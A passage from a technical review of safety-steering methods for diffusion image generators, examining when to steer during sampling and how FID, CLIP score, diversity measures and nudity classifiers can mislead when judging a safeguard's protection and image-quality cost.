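For example, suppose the worst possible drift doubles a path's distance from the boundary on the unsafe side and halves it on the safe side, while the push can raise h by 0.1 in total. A path that starts at h = −0.1 ends at 0 if the whole push comes at the start and at −0.1 if it comes at the end. A path that starts at h = 0.1 ends at 0.1 if the push comes at the start and at 0.15 if it comes at the end.

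The theorem is false as stated. If there is no push and h_start = 0.1, G(0) = 2 and δ = 0.2, the condition holds, but the drift can lower h to 0.05. A weaker result still holds. Enough early push brings an unsafe path to the boundary, where the drift vanishes and so can't carry the path back.

The assumption of weak drift is also hard to defend for early steps. The theorem requires weak drift from the first step, and its main conclusion is about early steps, but Kim and colleagues defend the assumption only for late steps. They argue that a path near the unsafe set must already be nearly clean, and that the denoiser changes little by then. Taken literally, the assumption means that no unsteered path crosses the boundary, so every run would be safe or unsafe from the beginning. The case for early steering must therefore rest on experiments.

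### Early-stopping experiments

Kim and colleagues varied the steering window for SAFREE with Safety-Guided Flow (SGF) on the three sets of nudity prompts. In one test they lengthened the window at constant strength. In another they reduced the strength as the window grew, so that the total amount of steering stayed the same. For instance, they used a strength of 0.03 from t = 1.0 to 0.8 and 0.01 from t = 1.0 to 0.4. In the third they moved a window of fixed length towards later steps. In all three tests, ASR was lowest when steering covered only the first 20 or 40 per cent of the time scale, and it rose as the window became longer or later. The Safe Denoiser showed the same pattern with one exception.

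The third test is the clearest evidence about timing, because the length and strength of steering stayed the same. The first result is more surprising, because a longer window only adds steering, which can never weaken the theorem's guarantee. Kim and colleagues suggest that prolonged steering destabilises denoising and leaves some samples stuck near the unsafe region. In their sample pictures, nudity sometimes reappeared as the window grew.

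However, the strength of 0.03 was 20 times the 0.0015 used for SGF's main benchmark results, so long windows may do less harm at the lower strength.

#### Effects on image quality

The quality tests compare early stopping with steering through the whole run. In one, Kim and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 3 to generate images of 500 ImageNet classes, steering them away from 50 training photographs of the same class to increase variety. FID was 29.77 without steering, 36.81 with full steering and 31.81 when steering stopped at t = 0.78. Stopping early avoided about 70 per cent of the increase in FID and kept about 80 per cent of the gain in variety, as measured by the Vendi score, which needs no reference images.

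With a higher CFG factor of 5.5, early stopping again kept FID low, at 35.87 compared with 39.91 for full steering. But its Vendi score was slightly below the unsteered model's, so it no longer improved diversity.

The second test used the model that had memorised Imagenette. The table shows what happened when steering started at t = 1.0 and stopped at different times.

| Steering stops at | FID | CLIP score | 95th percentile of similarity |
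|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 41.19 | 31.78 | 0.437 |
| t = 0.8 | 32.44 | 30.93 | 0.338 |
| t = 0.6 | 35.66 | 30.93 | 0.328 |
| t = 0.4 | 36.97 | 31.15 | 0.334 |
| t = 0.2 | 40.35 | 31.32 | 0.324 |
| t = 0.05 | 43.07 | 31.35 | 0.317 |

Steering during the first fifth of the time scale accounts for over 80 per cent of the reduction in similarity. Kim and colleagues' main results give a similarity of 0.328 instead of 0.338 for this setting, which would make the share even larger. Steering for longer lowers similarity a little further, whereas in the nudity tests it made protection worse. FID is better when steering stops early, while the CLIP score is slightly better when it continues.

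Both tests used the same strength for short and long windows, so stopping early also reduced the total amount of steering. They show that leaving out the later steering improves FID. They would have needed a late window as well to test whether steering early harms image quality less than steering late for the same length of time.

Early steering also works best in at least one text generator. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* reports the best results when most of the steering happens in roughly the first quarter of sampling.

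### SPELL's activity over time

SPELL has no fixed window, but its correction mostly stops by itself. Kirchhof and colleagues tracked 452 runs of Latent Diffusion in which SPELL pushed images apart to increase variety. The correction was usually less than 5 per cent of the size of the score and never more than 35 per cent. It was active in 40 per cent of runs at t = 0.8 and in 21 per cent at t = 0.6. Once it stopped, it often did not restart. A larger radius kept it active for longer.

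These figures show when SPELL acts, not necessarily when steering is most useful. Early estimates are blurry averages, and an average lies closer to each example than a typical finished picture does. If pictures are spread evenly around their mean and are typically 80 apart, the mean is about 57 from each of them. A radius of 60 would then trigger a correction early in nearly every run, even though most finished pictures would have been outside that radius without it.

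### The case for waiting

Koulischer and colleagues argue that the weight should start low and rise only when the unwanted class becomes likely. At the start, the probability u that the picture will be unwanted equals the overall share of unwanted images, so the odds weight is small if that share is small. In their runs with Stable Diffusion, the weight peaked at different steps depending on the prompt and the path. They also found that the earlier it became active, the more the picture changed. They therefore agree that early steering is powerful, but it can also alter harmless pictures.

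*Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that a negative prompt takes effect only after the ordinary prompt has produced the unwanted content, which the negative prompt then cancels. According to *VSF* (2025), the same study also found that a negative prompt applied too early could produce what it named, and that applying it later gave better results.

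*Enhancing Physical Plausibility in Video Generation by Reasoning the Implausibility* (2025) argues that steering is weak just when the layout forms, because the noise predictions for the two prompts hardly differ while x_t is almost pure noise. But converting these predictions into estimates of the clean image multiplies their difference by σ_t/α_t, which is about 10 when α_t is 0.1. A small early difference can therefore still matter, whether or not it is well aimed.

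Unwanted content is also easier to locate later in sampling. *SafeCtrl* (2025) finds the unsafe regions of a picture and then suppresses them. Its detector performed poorly in the noisy early steps and became consistently accurate only below a noise level of about 200 out of 1,000. *SafeCtrl* therefore steers mainly in the late steps, when the layout is fixed and it can change only what is inside those regions.

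### Can the two views be reconciled?

Part of the disagreement comes from the test prompts. The exact correction moves the denoiser by u (E_safe − E_unsafe), where u is the probability that the image is unwanted. Koulischer and colleagues tested on MNIST and CIFAR10, where the unwanted class makes up 10 per cent of the output, so the correction starts at a tenth of the gap between the two averages. Kim and colleagues tested on the MMA-Diffusion prompts, for which 96 per cent of unsteered images are unsafe, so it starts at nearly the whole gap.

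Dynamic Negative Guidance can steer too weakly when its weight starts too low. Choi and colleagues tested it on adversarial nudity prompts with a starting probability of 0.1, which gives an initial weight of 0.11. On their MMA-Diffusion set, 94.9 per cent of unsteered images were unsafe, so the exact weight would have started at about 19. With a temperature of 0.5, the estimated weight stayed close to zero and the attack success rate was 72.8 per cent. Raising the temperature to 1.5 cut the rate to 13.9 per cent, but sometimes left benign pictures blurred or oversaturated.

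Choi and colleagues blame the vagueness of concepts described in words, though the low starting probability probably contributed. They also found that at the higher temperature, capping the guidance scale at 50 raised ASR again, to 39.1 per cent, so much of the protection depended on extremely strong guidance, at scales above 50.

Waiting too long is risky because the exact weight amplifies the network's errors more and more as u approaches 1. Ideally, the weight should rise as soon as the evidence does, while the outcome can still change, so that steering waits for evidence but still acts early.

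The best time to steer depends on what the steering is meant to change, and it isn't always near the start of sampling. Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, trained one model on 1,000 CIFAR10 images and another on 50,000. The first copied its training images in 92.2 per cent of samples, and the second in none. They then replaced the first model's denoiser with the second's in one part of the noise range at a time. Copying fell to zero when they did this at medium noise, but stayed at 93.0 and 91.0 per cent when they did it at high and low noise respectively.

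The medium range covers noise-to-image ratios from 8.4 down to 0.14, or roughly t = 0.89 to 0.12 on the flow-matching scale. For this model, steering only at the very start might only lead to a different training image. Delaying prompt guidance to escape a copied image also depends on what happens in the middle of the noise range. A small partial copy, such as a watermark, is probably settled even later, because it changes only a few numbers in the latent.

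### Stopping rules

A fixed window is the simplest rule, and it takes no extra computing time. But it is the same for every prompt, and the best window for one target may be wrong for another. The same value of t can also correspond to different amounts of noise in different models, so a developer can't safely copy a window from one paper to another.

A threshold switches steering off for each picture separately. Examples are SPELL's radius and CRG's limit on its estimate of how strongly the unwanted concept is present. This leaves alone pictures that never come near the unwanted content, provided the test works on blurry early estimates. Detecting that a picture is becoming unsafe seems easier than locating the unsafe part. Tan and colleagues' judges could separate unsafe from safe prompts early, while SafeCtrl's detector needed a much clearer picture.

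A self-limiting weight shrinks as the problem goes away. CRG's weight is proportional to the amount by which the estimate exceeds the threshold, so CRG combines a threshold with a self-limiting weight. Choi and colleagues compared this weight with a constant weight and the odds weight on Stable Diffusion 1.4. All three methods used the same steering direction, calculated from the same negative prompt, so the comparison isolates the choice of weight. P4D is another set of adversarial prompts, and FID measures the distance from the unsteered model's images.

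| Weight | P4D ASR | MMA-Diffusion ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (negative prompting) | 0.338 | 0.453 | 51.74 | 30.49 |
| Odds (Dynamic Negative Guidance) | 0.225 | 0.139 | 55.97 | 30.79 |
| Threshold and self-limiting (CRG) | 0.026 | 0.164 | 36.05 | 30.85 |

CRG changes benign pictures least, and its lead was larger with a deterministic sampler, where its FID was 17.57, compared with 45.54 for the constant weight. On SDXL, though, the two were almost equal, at 44.77 and 44.81. On Stable Diffusion 3, the odds weight had the best FID, at 34.06, and matched CRG's ASR of 2.4 per cent on MMA-Diffusion. None of the three used a fixed early window, so the comparison doesn't show whether a constant weight that stopped early would have done as well.

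Results for DSC suggest that steering for a long time need not damage images if the correction adapts. *Decoupled Safety Control* reports that adding DSC to SAFREE gave a lower ASR on MMA-Diffusion and a better FID than adding SGF, even though DSC steers for much longer than SGF, which stopped at t = 0.6. The two methods also steer in different directions, so the difference in results isn't evidence that later steering is better in itself.

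*SP-Guard* (2025) uses the first few steps to estimate how unsafe the prompt is, by comparing noise predictions for the prompt with those for a list of unsafe concepts. It then sets the guidance scale to its maximum and lowers it in the later steps. Steering therefore starts after the method has some evidence about the prompt, but while most of the layout can still change.

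## What image quality means, and how to read a trade-off

FID and CLIP scores often disagree about a safeguard. Adding Decoupled Safety Control (DSC) to SAFREE, for example, improved FID but lowered the CLIP score. Both results can be right, because "image quality" can mean at least four things:

- how good a single picture looks
- how much of the variety of real images the generator covers
- how well pictures follow the prompt
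- how little steering changes the pictures that harmless prompts produce

A generator that returned the same excellent portrait for every request for a dog would make good pictures that fit the prompt, but its outputs would have almost no variety.

### Which scores measure what

People can judge how good a picture looks, but its content also affects their ratings. In the Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) survey, raters may have preferred some steered pictures because they showed happier subjects. Automatic alternatives to human ratings include aesthetic scores, which a model predicts from the picture alone, and ImageReward, which also uses the prompt, so its score reflects both how good the picture looks and how well it follows the prompt.

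Precision also concerns single pictures. It is the share of generated images that fall close to real ones in a network's feature space. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) outlines the calculation. Each real image gets a ball that reaches as far as one of its nearest real neighbours, and a generated image counts if it lands in at least one ball. An image can count even if it shows the wrong thing, as many did in the Chihuahua test.

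Recall measures variety by swapping the two sets. The balls now surround the generated images, and recall is the share of real images that fall inside them. The Vendi score is the effective number of distinct images in a batch, calculated from the similarity between each pair. For two images, the score is 2 if they have nothing in common, 1 if they are identical, and about 1.75 if their similarity is 0.5.

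Neither the Vendi score nor recall reliably separates useful variety from damage. In the ImageNet test of Safety-Guided Flow (SGF), Kim and colleagues also ran SPELL at the same high strength. SPELL doubled the Vendi score, from 2.88 to 5.87, and raised recall from 0.139 to 0.353, but precision fell from 0.883 to 0.521. Much of the extra variety therefore came from pictures that no longer looked real. Recall may have risen partly because scattered pictures are far from their neighbours, so the balls drawn around them are larger and contain more real images. The two measures can also disagree: when SGF steered through the whole run, the Vendi score rose from 2.88 to 3.13 while recall fell from 0.139 to 0.119.

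CLIP score is the usual measure of how well pictures follow the prompt. Papers report its average, which can be the same for different kinds of damage. A drop of 0.6 points in the average could mean that every picture fits its prompt slightly less well, or that 4 per cent of the pictures lose 15 points each and the rest are unchanged.

Researchers can check how much steering changes harmless pictures by comparing steered and unsteered pictures made from the same starting noise (the same "seed"), either by eye or with a similarity score. The choice of score matters because LPIPS mainly reflects colour and texture, while DreamSim also captures layout, pose and content. Any same-seed comparison counts a change against steering even when the picture is no worse.

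Comparing whole batches avoids this problem. Choi and colleagues calculated FID with the unsteered model's pictures as the reference. *Diverse Sampling in Diffusion Models with Divergence-Free Particle Guidance* compares each steered batch with a different batch of unsteered pictures, so shared starting noise can't improve the score. These comparisons measure how far steering shifts the model's distribution, but they also count any improvement on the unsteered model as a loss of quality.

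### What FID calculates

FID measures looks and variety together. A network called Inception-v3 turns each image into 2,048 numbers, its features. A program then calculates the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the features for the reference images (r) and the generated images (g). The covariance matrix records how widely each feature varies and how the features vary together. *Predict to Skip* (2026) gives the formula:

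FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2))

Tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, the formula reduces to

FID = (m_r − m_g)² + (s_r − s_g)²

where m is the mean and s is the standard deviation.

Suppose 90 per cent of the images have a feature value of 0, and the other 10 per cent, which are unwanted, have a value of 1. The full data have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A perfect safe sampler produces only images with a value of 0, so its mean and standard deviation are both 0. Its FID is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10 against the full data and 0 against the data without the unwanted images.

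An unsteered model that reproduces the full data has the opposite scores, 0 against the full data and 0.10 against the filtered data. Correct removal can therefore look like damage or like an improvement, depending on the reference images.

In this example, the penalty for correct removal equals the share of images removed, so removing 1 per cent would give a penalty of only 0.01. The reference set therefore matters most when the unwanted category is large, as in the experiment on female faces. COCO presumably contains very little nudity, so filtering nudity out of it would hardly change the scores on the nudity benchmark.

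FD-DINOv2 uses the same formula with features from a different network, a large version of DINOv2, as *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) explains. According to *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Stein and colleagues recommended the change in 2023 after finding that Inception features poorly match human judgments of modern generators. The score still depends on the reference set.

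#### What the formula leaves out

The mean and covariance don't fully describe a distribution. In the one-feature example, a generator that produces −0.2 half the time and 0.4 half the time also has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Its FID against the full data is 0, even though it never produces either of the real values.

The same thing can happen with images. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started with 512 images of random noise and adjusted them until the mean and covariance of their features were close to those of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 of 512 real ImageNet photographs that were not in the reference set. Chen also built sets of artificial features that scored misleadingly well on the same formula with DINO, a network from the same family as DINOv2.

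A safeguard is very unlikely to produce such images by accident. Smaller errors of the same kind are more plausible, because steering can shift the features towards the reference without making the images better.

### Why adding protection can improve FID

On the nudity benchmark, SAFREE has an FID of 25.29. Adding the Safe Denoiser lowers it to 22.55, and adding DSC instead lowers it to 20.95. Both are better than the unsteered model's 25.04. This is surprising because these scores come from COCO captions, which describe nothing unwanted. A safeguard should leave images of these captions unchanged, so at best FID should stay the same.

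Kim and colleagues suggest that strong classifier-free guidance (CFG) had already reduced the variety of the pictures. The Safe Denoiser relies less on the text, so it may restore some of that variety. They report seeing more variety among pictures for the same prompt, but give no measurements. They also warn that a small improvement in FID may not be visible in the pictures.

Other research supports parts of this explanation. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) found that recall and the Vendi score fell as the CFG factor of Stable Diffusion 1.4 rose from 3.5 to 7.5. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that strong guidance reduces the overall variety of pictures when applied early in sampling and the variety of their details when applied late. The Safe Denoiser steers early, when the larger loss of variety occurs.

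FID on COCO also seems to depend more on variety than on looks. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) generated COCO images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 at eight settings, ranging from 15 to 50 denoising steps. Across the settings, recall explained 83 per cent of the variation in FID, and precision explained 68 per cent. More steps generally improved ImageReward but made FID worse. So on this dataset, a generator can get a better FID by making more varied pictures that people would like less.

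The claim that steering away from images restores useful variety is the weakest part of the argument. If it did so in general, SLD's FID should improve too, but it rose from 36.47 to 36.59 with the Safe Denoiser and to 36.83 with SGF. This is only a weak test of the Safe Denoiser, because Kim and colleagues set its strength to 0.03 with SLD, compared with 0.33 with SAFREE. In the ImageNet test, SGF raised the Vendi score but worsened FID. That result may not apply to harmless captions, because the sampler was steering away from photographs of the class it was supposed to draw.

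DSC also doesn't fit the explanation, because it has the best FID of all but steers with words instead of pushing away from example images. Like the Safe Denoiser, it lowers SAFREE's CLIP score. Both methods may simply weaken the prompt's influence, in which case a lower CFG factor could have had the same effect without any safeguard.

A developer could check this by lowering the unsteered model's CFG factor until its CLIP score matched that of the steered model. If FID improved as much as it did with steering, the gain shouldn't be attributed to the safeguard. The benchmark includes only one unsteered setting, so it doesn't allow this comparison.

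#### Random errors can look like variety

FID can also improve because steering adds errors. Suppose a feature of real images has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and strong CFG has kept the generator's mean at 0 but reduced its standard deviation to 0.7. Its FID is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Now suppose steering adds a random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, unrelated to what the picture shows. The variances add up to 0.49 + 0.51 = 1, which matches real images, so FID drops to 0 even though the errors have made the pictures less accurate.

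Precision and recall would help to distinguish useful variety, which should raise recall and leave precision roughly the same, from random errors, which should lower precision. The main benchmark reports neither measure. Chen proposes a test called ZID, which can indicate whether generated images are spread too narrowly or too widely compared with real ones. FID can't distinguish these two faults because it has no sign. As the CFG factor of one ImageNet model rose, its images went from being spread too widely to too narrowly.

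FID is also a poor guide to the denoiser's accuracy. In *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) averaged the predictions of five networks trained on CIFAR10. The average had a slightly lower denoising error than a typical single network (0.0280 vs. 0.0284) but a worse FID (4.98 vs. 4.79). When they added small random errors to a network's predictions, FID changed erratically. An FID improvement of two or three points after steering is therefore no evidence that the sampler has come closer to the safe distribution.

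A lower FID doesn't prove that pictures look better to people. In the ImageNet test, using SGF throughout sampling worsened FID by seven points but raised the automatic aesthetic score from 5.55 to 5.73.

### The trade-off frontier

Each setting of a safeguard gives some level of protection and image quality, so a researcher can plot it as a point on a graph of the two. One setting beats another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The trade-off frontier is the set of settings that no other setting beats. A developer who cares only about these two measures should choose a setting on the frontier, but which one depends on how much quality they would give up for more protection.

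SAFREE is better than SLD on both ASR and FID. When the Safe Denoiser and SGF are each added to SAFREE, neither is better on both measures. On the Ring-A-Bell prompts, the Safe Denoiser has an ASR of 0.127 and an FID of 22.55, while SGF has a lower ASR of 0.051 but a worse FID of 23.73. Kim and colleagues fairly describe SGF as bringing "consistent safety gains with little impact on image quality", but calling the impact "little" is a judgment about how much a point of FID matters.

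The frontier also depends on which quality score is on the axis. With FID and the Ring-A-Bell ASR, SAFREE with DSC beats every other combination in the benchmark's tables for methods built on SLD or SAFREE, and also the unsteered model, so there seems to be no trade-off at all. With CLIP score in place of FID, there is a clear trade-off:

| Method | Ring-A-Bell ASR | COCO CLIP score | Beaten on these two measures? |
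|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.797 | 31.38 | No |
| SAFREE | 0.278 | 30.98 | No |
| SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | 0.127 | 30.66 | No |
| SAFREE + SGF | 0.051 | 30.36 | Yes, by DSC |
| SAFREE + DSC | 0.025 | 30.36 | No |

#### Comparing methods at equal protection

Most safeguards have a strength setting, and a weaker setting usually reduces image quality less. A table with one row per method may therefore compare a weak setting of one method with a strong setting of another. A fair comparison measures the loss of quality from each method at the same level of protection.

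Even within one method, settings with similar ASRs can differ in image quality. At an ASR of about 8 per cent, Concept Removal Guidance (CRG) had an FID of 52 when Choi and colleagues lowered its threshold but only 40 when they raised its multiplier. Comparing the low-threshold setting with a much weaker multiplier would have shown mainly that stronger steering changes images more.

*Diverse Sampling in Diffusion Models with Divergence-Free Particle Guidance* compares the image quality of methods for increasing variety at low, medium and high target levels of variety. For each method, the researchers adjust one parameter until the images reach each target and keep the other parameters fixed. One method could not reach the targets on SDXL, so they left it out for that model. The same procedure would work for safeguards, though failing to reach a required level of protection would itself be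 an important result.

When a paper reports only one setting per method, a random mixture of two methods can serve as a rough baseline for judging a third. Suppose an operator uses SAFREE alone for 70 per cent of requests, chosen at random, and adds DSC for the other 30 per cent. On the MMA-Diffusion prompts, the ASR would be 0.7 × 0.601 + 0.3 × 0.167 = 0.471, almost the same as the 0.469 for SAFREE with the Safe Denoiser. The average CLIP score on COCO would be 30.79, slightly better than the 30.66 with the Safe Denoiser. By these two measures, adding the Safe Denoiser to SAFREE does no better than adding DSC to a random 30 per cent of requests.

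The mixture would be a bad safeguard in practice, since an attacker could keep trying until a request got the weaker protection. The calculation also works only for averages such as ASR and CLIP score. FID depends on the mean and covariance of the whole batch, so the FID of a mixture is not the average of the two FIDs.

### Harmless prompts and risky prompts

Steering should leave images from harmless prompts almost unchanged, so any loss of quality there is unwanted. Images from risky prompts have to change. If somebody asks for a nude on a beach and the sampler produces a clothed person there, the CLIP score should fall, because the picture no longer shows everything in the prompt. A same-seed comparison should also show a large difference. Averaging scores across both kinds of prompt would mix these intended changes with the unwanted loss of quality.

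A selective safeguard should therefore lower the CLIP score more on risky prompts than on harmless ones. The table shows how much each step lowered the score on COCO, whose prompts are harmless, and on CoPro, which covers seven categories of harm. The figures come from Kim and colleagues and *Decoupled Safety Control*.

| Step | Loss on COCO | Loss on CoPro |
|---|---|---|
| Adding SAFREE to the unsteered model | 0.40 | 0.90 |
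| Adding the Safe Denoiser to SAFREE | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Adding DSC to SAFREE | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Adding SLD to the unsteered model | 2.10 | 0.16 |

As expected, SAFREE loses more than twice as much image quality on CoPro as on COCO. The Safe Denoiser loses about the same on both. DSC loses slightly more on COCO's harmless captions, although its routing is meant to protect them. SLD loses 13 times as much on COCO as on CoPro, a gap so large that the two tests may have used different settings. CoPro is also an imperfect sample of risky prompts. A classifier flagged only about 22 per cent of the pictures generated from it without steering, so many of the rest may have needed no change.

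For risky prompts, quality means the picture still looks good and shows the allowed part of the request. One way to check is to ask a judge whether the scene is still relevant, as Kil and colleagues do with their "irrelevant" label. They point out that a low rate of flagged images isn't evidence of quality, since random noise would also pass a nudity test.

A more exact check would compare steered pictures with safe pictures that the unsteered model makes for the same prompts, which generate-and-discard can supply. The MMA-Diffusion prompts require about 26 runs per kept picture, so 1,000 reference pictures would take about 23 hours on the graphics card that Kim and colleagues used. People would have to check the kept pictures, because so many outputs are unsafe that even a good classifier would miss many of them.

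### Errors in the safety score

The protection axis is uncertain too. The nudity benchmark relies on NudeNet with a cut-off of 0.6, and NudeNet makes mistakes in both directions.

Suppose a classifier catches 90 per cent of nude pictures and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. If half the pictures are nude, the two kinds of error cancel out and the measured attack success rate (ASR) is 0.50. If a safeguard lowers the true rate to 0.05, the measured ASR is 0.14, so a tenfold improvement looks less than fourfold. A safeguard that removed all nudity would still have a measured ASR of 0.10. Small differences in ASR among strong safeguards may therefore reflect how often the classifier wrongly flags their harmless pictures.

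#### False alarms

Some false alarms come from the definition of nudity. NudeNet detects separate body parts, and *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) counts nine of them, including bare feet, armpits and bellies, with the same cut-off of 0.6. *ScaleErasure* (2026) reports 1,042 detections for an autoregressive image generator on the I2P prompts, of which 485 were armpits, 195 were bellies and 31 were feet, together 68 per cent. A safeguard could greatly lower this total by drawing people in long sleeves. Kim and colleagues use a single nudity probability instead of counting body parts, so two papers with the same cut-off may be measuring different things.

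Other false alarms are plain errors. *VisualErase* (2026) describes a method for removing concepts from a model. After the removal, NudeNet still flagged 36 of 118 pictures, but a stricter test that also used a vision-language model, LlavaGuard, found no recognisable explicit anatomy in any of them. Armour, puppets, men's torsos and censorship-style blurring could all trigger NudeNet. In a check against known answers, the stricter test raised no false alarms but missed 4 of 19 explicit pictures.

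The measured rate of unsafe images can depend heavily on the tool used to detect them. *TEA* (2026) reports results for images that FLUX.1-dev generated from MMA-Diffusion prompts. NudeNet flagged 67.9 per cent of them and LlavaGuard flagged 11.5 per cent. With the paper's concept-removal method, the rates fell to 12.2 and 0.3 per cent. Both tools show a large improvement, but their rates for the original model are very different, partly because LlavaGuard doesn't treat bare skin on a clothed person as unsafe in itself.

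Raising NudeNet's cut-off reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more nudity. Kil and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.8 to limit false alarms when they scored their pictures.

#### Missed images and unequal errors

NudeNet can also make a safeguard look better than it is. *Decoupled Safety Control* had five judges, including a panel of people, assess the same pictures generated from the MMA-Diffusion prompts. The table shows the percentage each judge rated unsafe.

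| Judge | SLD + SGF | SLD + DSC | SAFREE + SGF | SAFREE + DSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 29.7 | 16.9 | 42.3 | 16.7 |
| Q16 | 31.2 | 18.1 | 43.7 | 17.4 |
| ShieldGemma2 | 43.1 | 12.8 | 51.4 | 7.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.2 | 12.1 | 48.7 | 6.9 |
| People | 44.1 | 15.3 | 47.9 | 13.1 |

If the human judgments are correct, NudeNet underestimated the share of unsafe images for SGF and slightly overestimated it for DSC. So a researcher can't correct ASR by multiplying every method's result by the same number. The error depends on the kind of images that remain after a safeguard is applied, such as partly hidden bodies or harmless bare skin.

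Large differences between methods hold whichever judge is used, but smaller ones depend more on the judge. All five judges scored DSC as much safer than SGF, whether the two were added to SLD or to SAFREE. SLD with SGF was 12.6 percentage points ahead of SAFREE with SGF when NudeNet judged the images, but only 3.8 points ahead when people did.

These errors also affect comparisons between methods matched for protection. The two versions of DSC are almost equal when measured with NudeNet, at 16.9 and 16.7 per cent, but when measured with ShieldGemma2, the version built on SAFREE lets through little more than half as many unsafe pictures as the other. A researcher who matches methods using one classifier should therefore check the match a second way before comparing image quality, preferably by having people look at a sample of the pictures.

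## Measuring the cost reliably across datasets

Tan and colleagues measured an FID of 20.50 for unsteered Stable Diffusion 1.4 on COCO captions, while Kim and colleagues measured 25.04. Neither test included a safeguard, yet the scores differ by more than many of the changes that papers attribute to steering. A steered FID therefore means little unless the same researchers also scored the unsteered model in the same way. The difference between the steered and unsteered scores is the measured loss in image quality, but it still depends on the number of images, the reference data, the feature network, chance and the model.

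### Too few images

FID compares the mean and covariance of image features, which researchers estimate from a limited number of images. Estimation errors in either direction usually raise the score because FID adds up squared differences.

For example, suppose there is only one feature, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the generator is perfect, the true FID is 0. In a batch of 25 images, the average squared error of the mean is 1/25, or 0.04, and the error in the standard deviation adds about 0.02. The measured FID is therefore about 0.06 on average. With 500 images, it is about 0.003.

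In practice, FID uses 2,048 features, so the covariance matrix contains about 2.1 million distinct entries. A batch of 480 images can vary in at most 479 independent directions, which leaves at least 1,569 directions with no measured variation. This shows up in FID as a difference from the reference images, even if a larger batch from the same generator would have varied in those directions.

*M3-Score* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera, 2026) measured the effect by comparing real brain scans with the output of one diffusion model, drawing ten new samples at each size. The table also shows the paper's own fidelity score, M3. The spread is the standard deviation between samples as a percentage of the mean.

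| Images per set | Mean FID | FID spread | Mean M3 | M3 spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 169.5 | 9.0% | 0.0734 | 13.0% |
| 50 | 132.6 | 4.3% | 0.0717 | 9.7% |
| 100 | 112.0 | 3.6% | 0.0750 | 6.7% |
| 200 | 88.2 | 2.3% | 0.0722 | 5.6% |
| 500 | 67.3 | 1.3% | 0.0732 | 1.3% |

Every row uses the same generator, but its mean FID falls from 169.5 with 25 images to 67.3 with 500. A much weaker generator, trained on a different type of brain scan, scored 173.4 with 500 images, so testing the better generator with only 25 would make it look almost as bad.

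M3 stays nearly constant because it uses an unbiased version of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance that Safety-Guided Flow is based on. The ordinary version includes each image's similarity to itself, which is always 1, and the unbiased version leaves these self-comparisons out. They make up 4 per cent of the pairs within a set of 25 images but only 0.2 per cent in a set of 500, so including them distorts small samples more. M3 still varied more than FID between samples of fewer than 500 images, because removing the bias does not remove the noise.

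Recall also depends on the number of generated images, because the balls drawn around them grow when there are fewer images. When Nishankar and colleagues discarded 80 per cent of the generated scans, recall rose from 0.086 to 0.308, although discarding scans cannot add variety. Coverage, a related measure that draws the balls around the real images instead, correctly fell from 0.384 to 0.152.

#### When the cost changes sign

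Min Jin Chong and David Forsyth proved in 2020 that the bias depends on the generator. A safeguard can change the generator's output enough to change the bias, so subtracting the unsteered score may not remove it.

In the one-feature example, suppose steering reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.9. The true FID rises from 0 to 0.01, so steering makes quality worse. But less varied images also give a more stable estimate of the mean. With 10 images, the measured FID averages 0.155 without steering and 0.140 with it, so steering seems to improve quality. With 1,000 images, the averages are 0.0015 without steering and 0.0113 with it, which correctly indicates that quality gets worse.

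The same reversal appears in a test from *Differential Vector Erasure* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method, DVE, steers flow-matching models using an unwanted phrase and a safe one, such as "nudity" and "dressed". At each step, DVE subtracts the velocity for the unwanted phrase from the velocity for the safe one. It corrects the velocity for the user's prompt along this direction only if that velocity points far enough towards the unwanted concept. With DVE, NudeNet detected 146 exposed body parts in the pictures FLUX.1-dev generated from the I2P prompts, down from 605.

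Zhang and colleagues measured FID on COCO with 480 generated images and again with 10,000.

| Concept removed | FID, 480 images | FID, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| None (unsteered) | 115.27 | 21.32 |
| Nudity | 108.99 | 21.70 |
| Church | 112.60 | 22.17 |
| Van Gogh's style | 114.10 | 22.39 |

Removing nudity seems to improve FID by 6.28 points with 480 images, but worsens it by 0.38 with 10,000. The change in FID also switches sign for the other two concepts.

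Zhang and colleagues defend the small sample by arguing that it ranks the methods in the same order as the larger one. DVE beats EraseAnything, a fine-tuning method, at both sample sizes for all three concepts. But for nudity, its lead shrinks from 8.09 points to 0.05, and the comparison with the unsteered model reverses.

They also point out that they averaged the 480-image scores over 12 objects when testing object removal. Averaging reduces random error but not bias. All 12 scores are also compared with the same unsteered baseline, so if that baseline is off by chance, every comparison is affected.

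The 10,000-image result for nudity is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues took the unsteered score of 21.32 from the EraseAnything paper instead of measuring it themselves. Differences in how two groups resize or compress images can change FID noticeably, so the increase of 0.38 might have nothing to do with steering. The 480-image test is not good evidence of an improvement, and the larger test suggests a small loss of quality but doesn't establish it.

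Papers don't always make the sample size clear. Kim and colleagues label a column of their results "COCO-30K" but describe using 10,000 images. The original SLD test used 30,000 captions, so a reader who relied on the label could unknowingly compare scores with different amounts of bias.

### How the reference images affect the result

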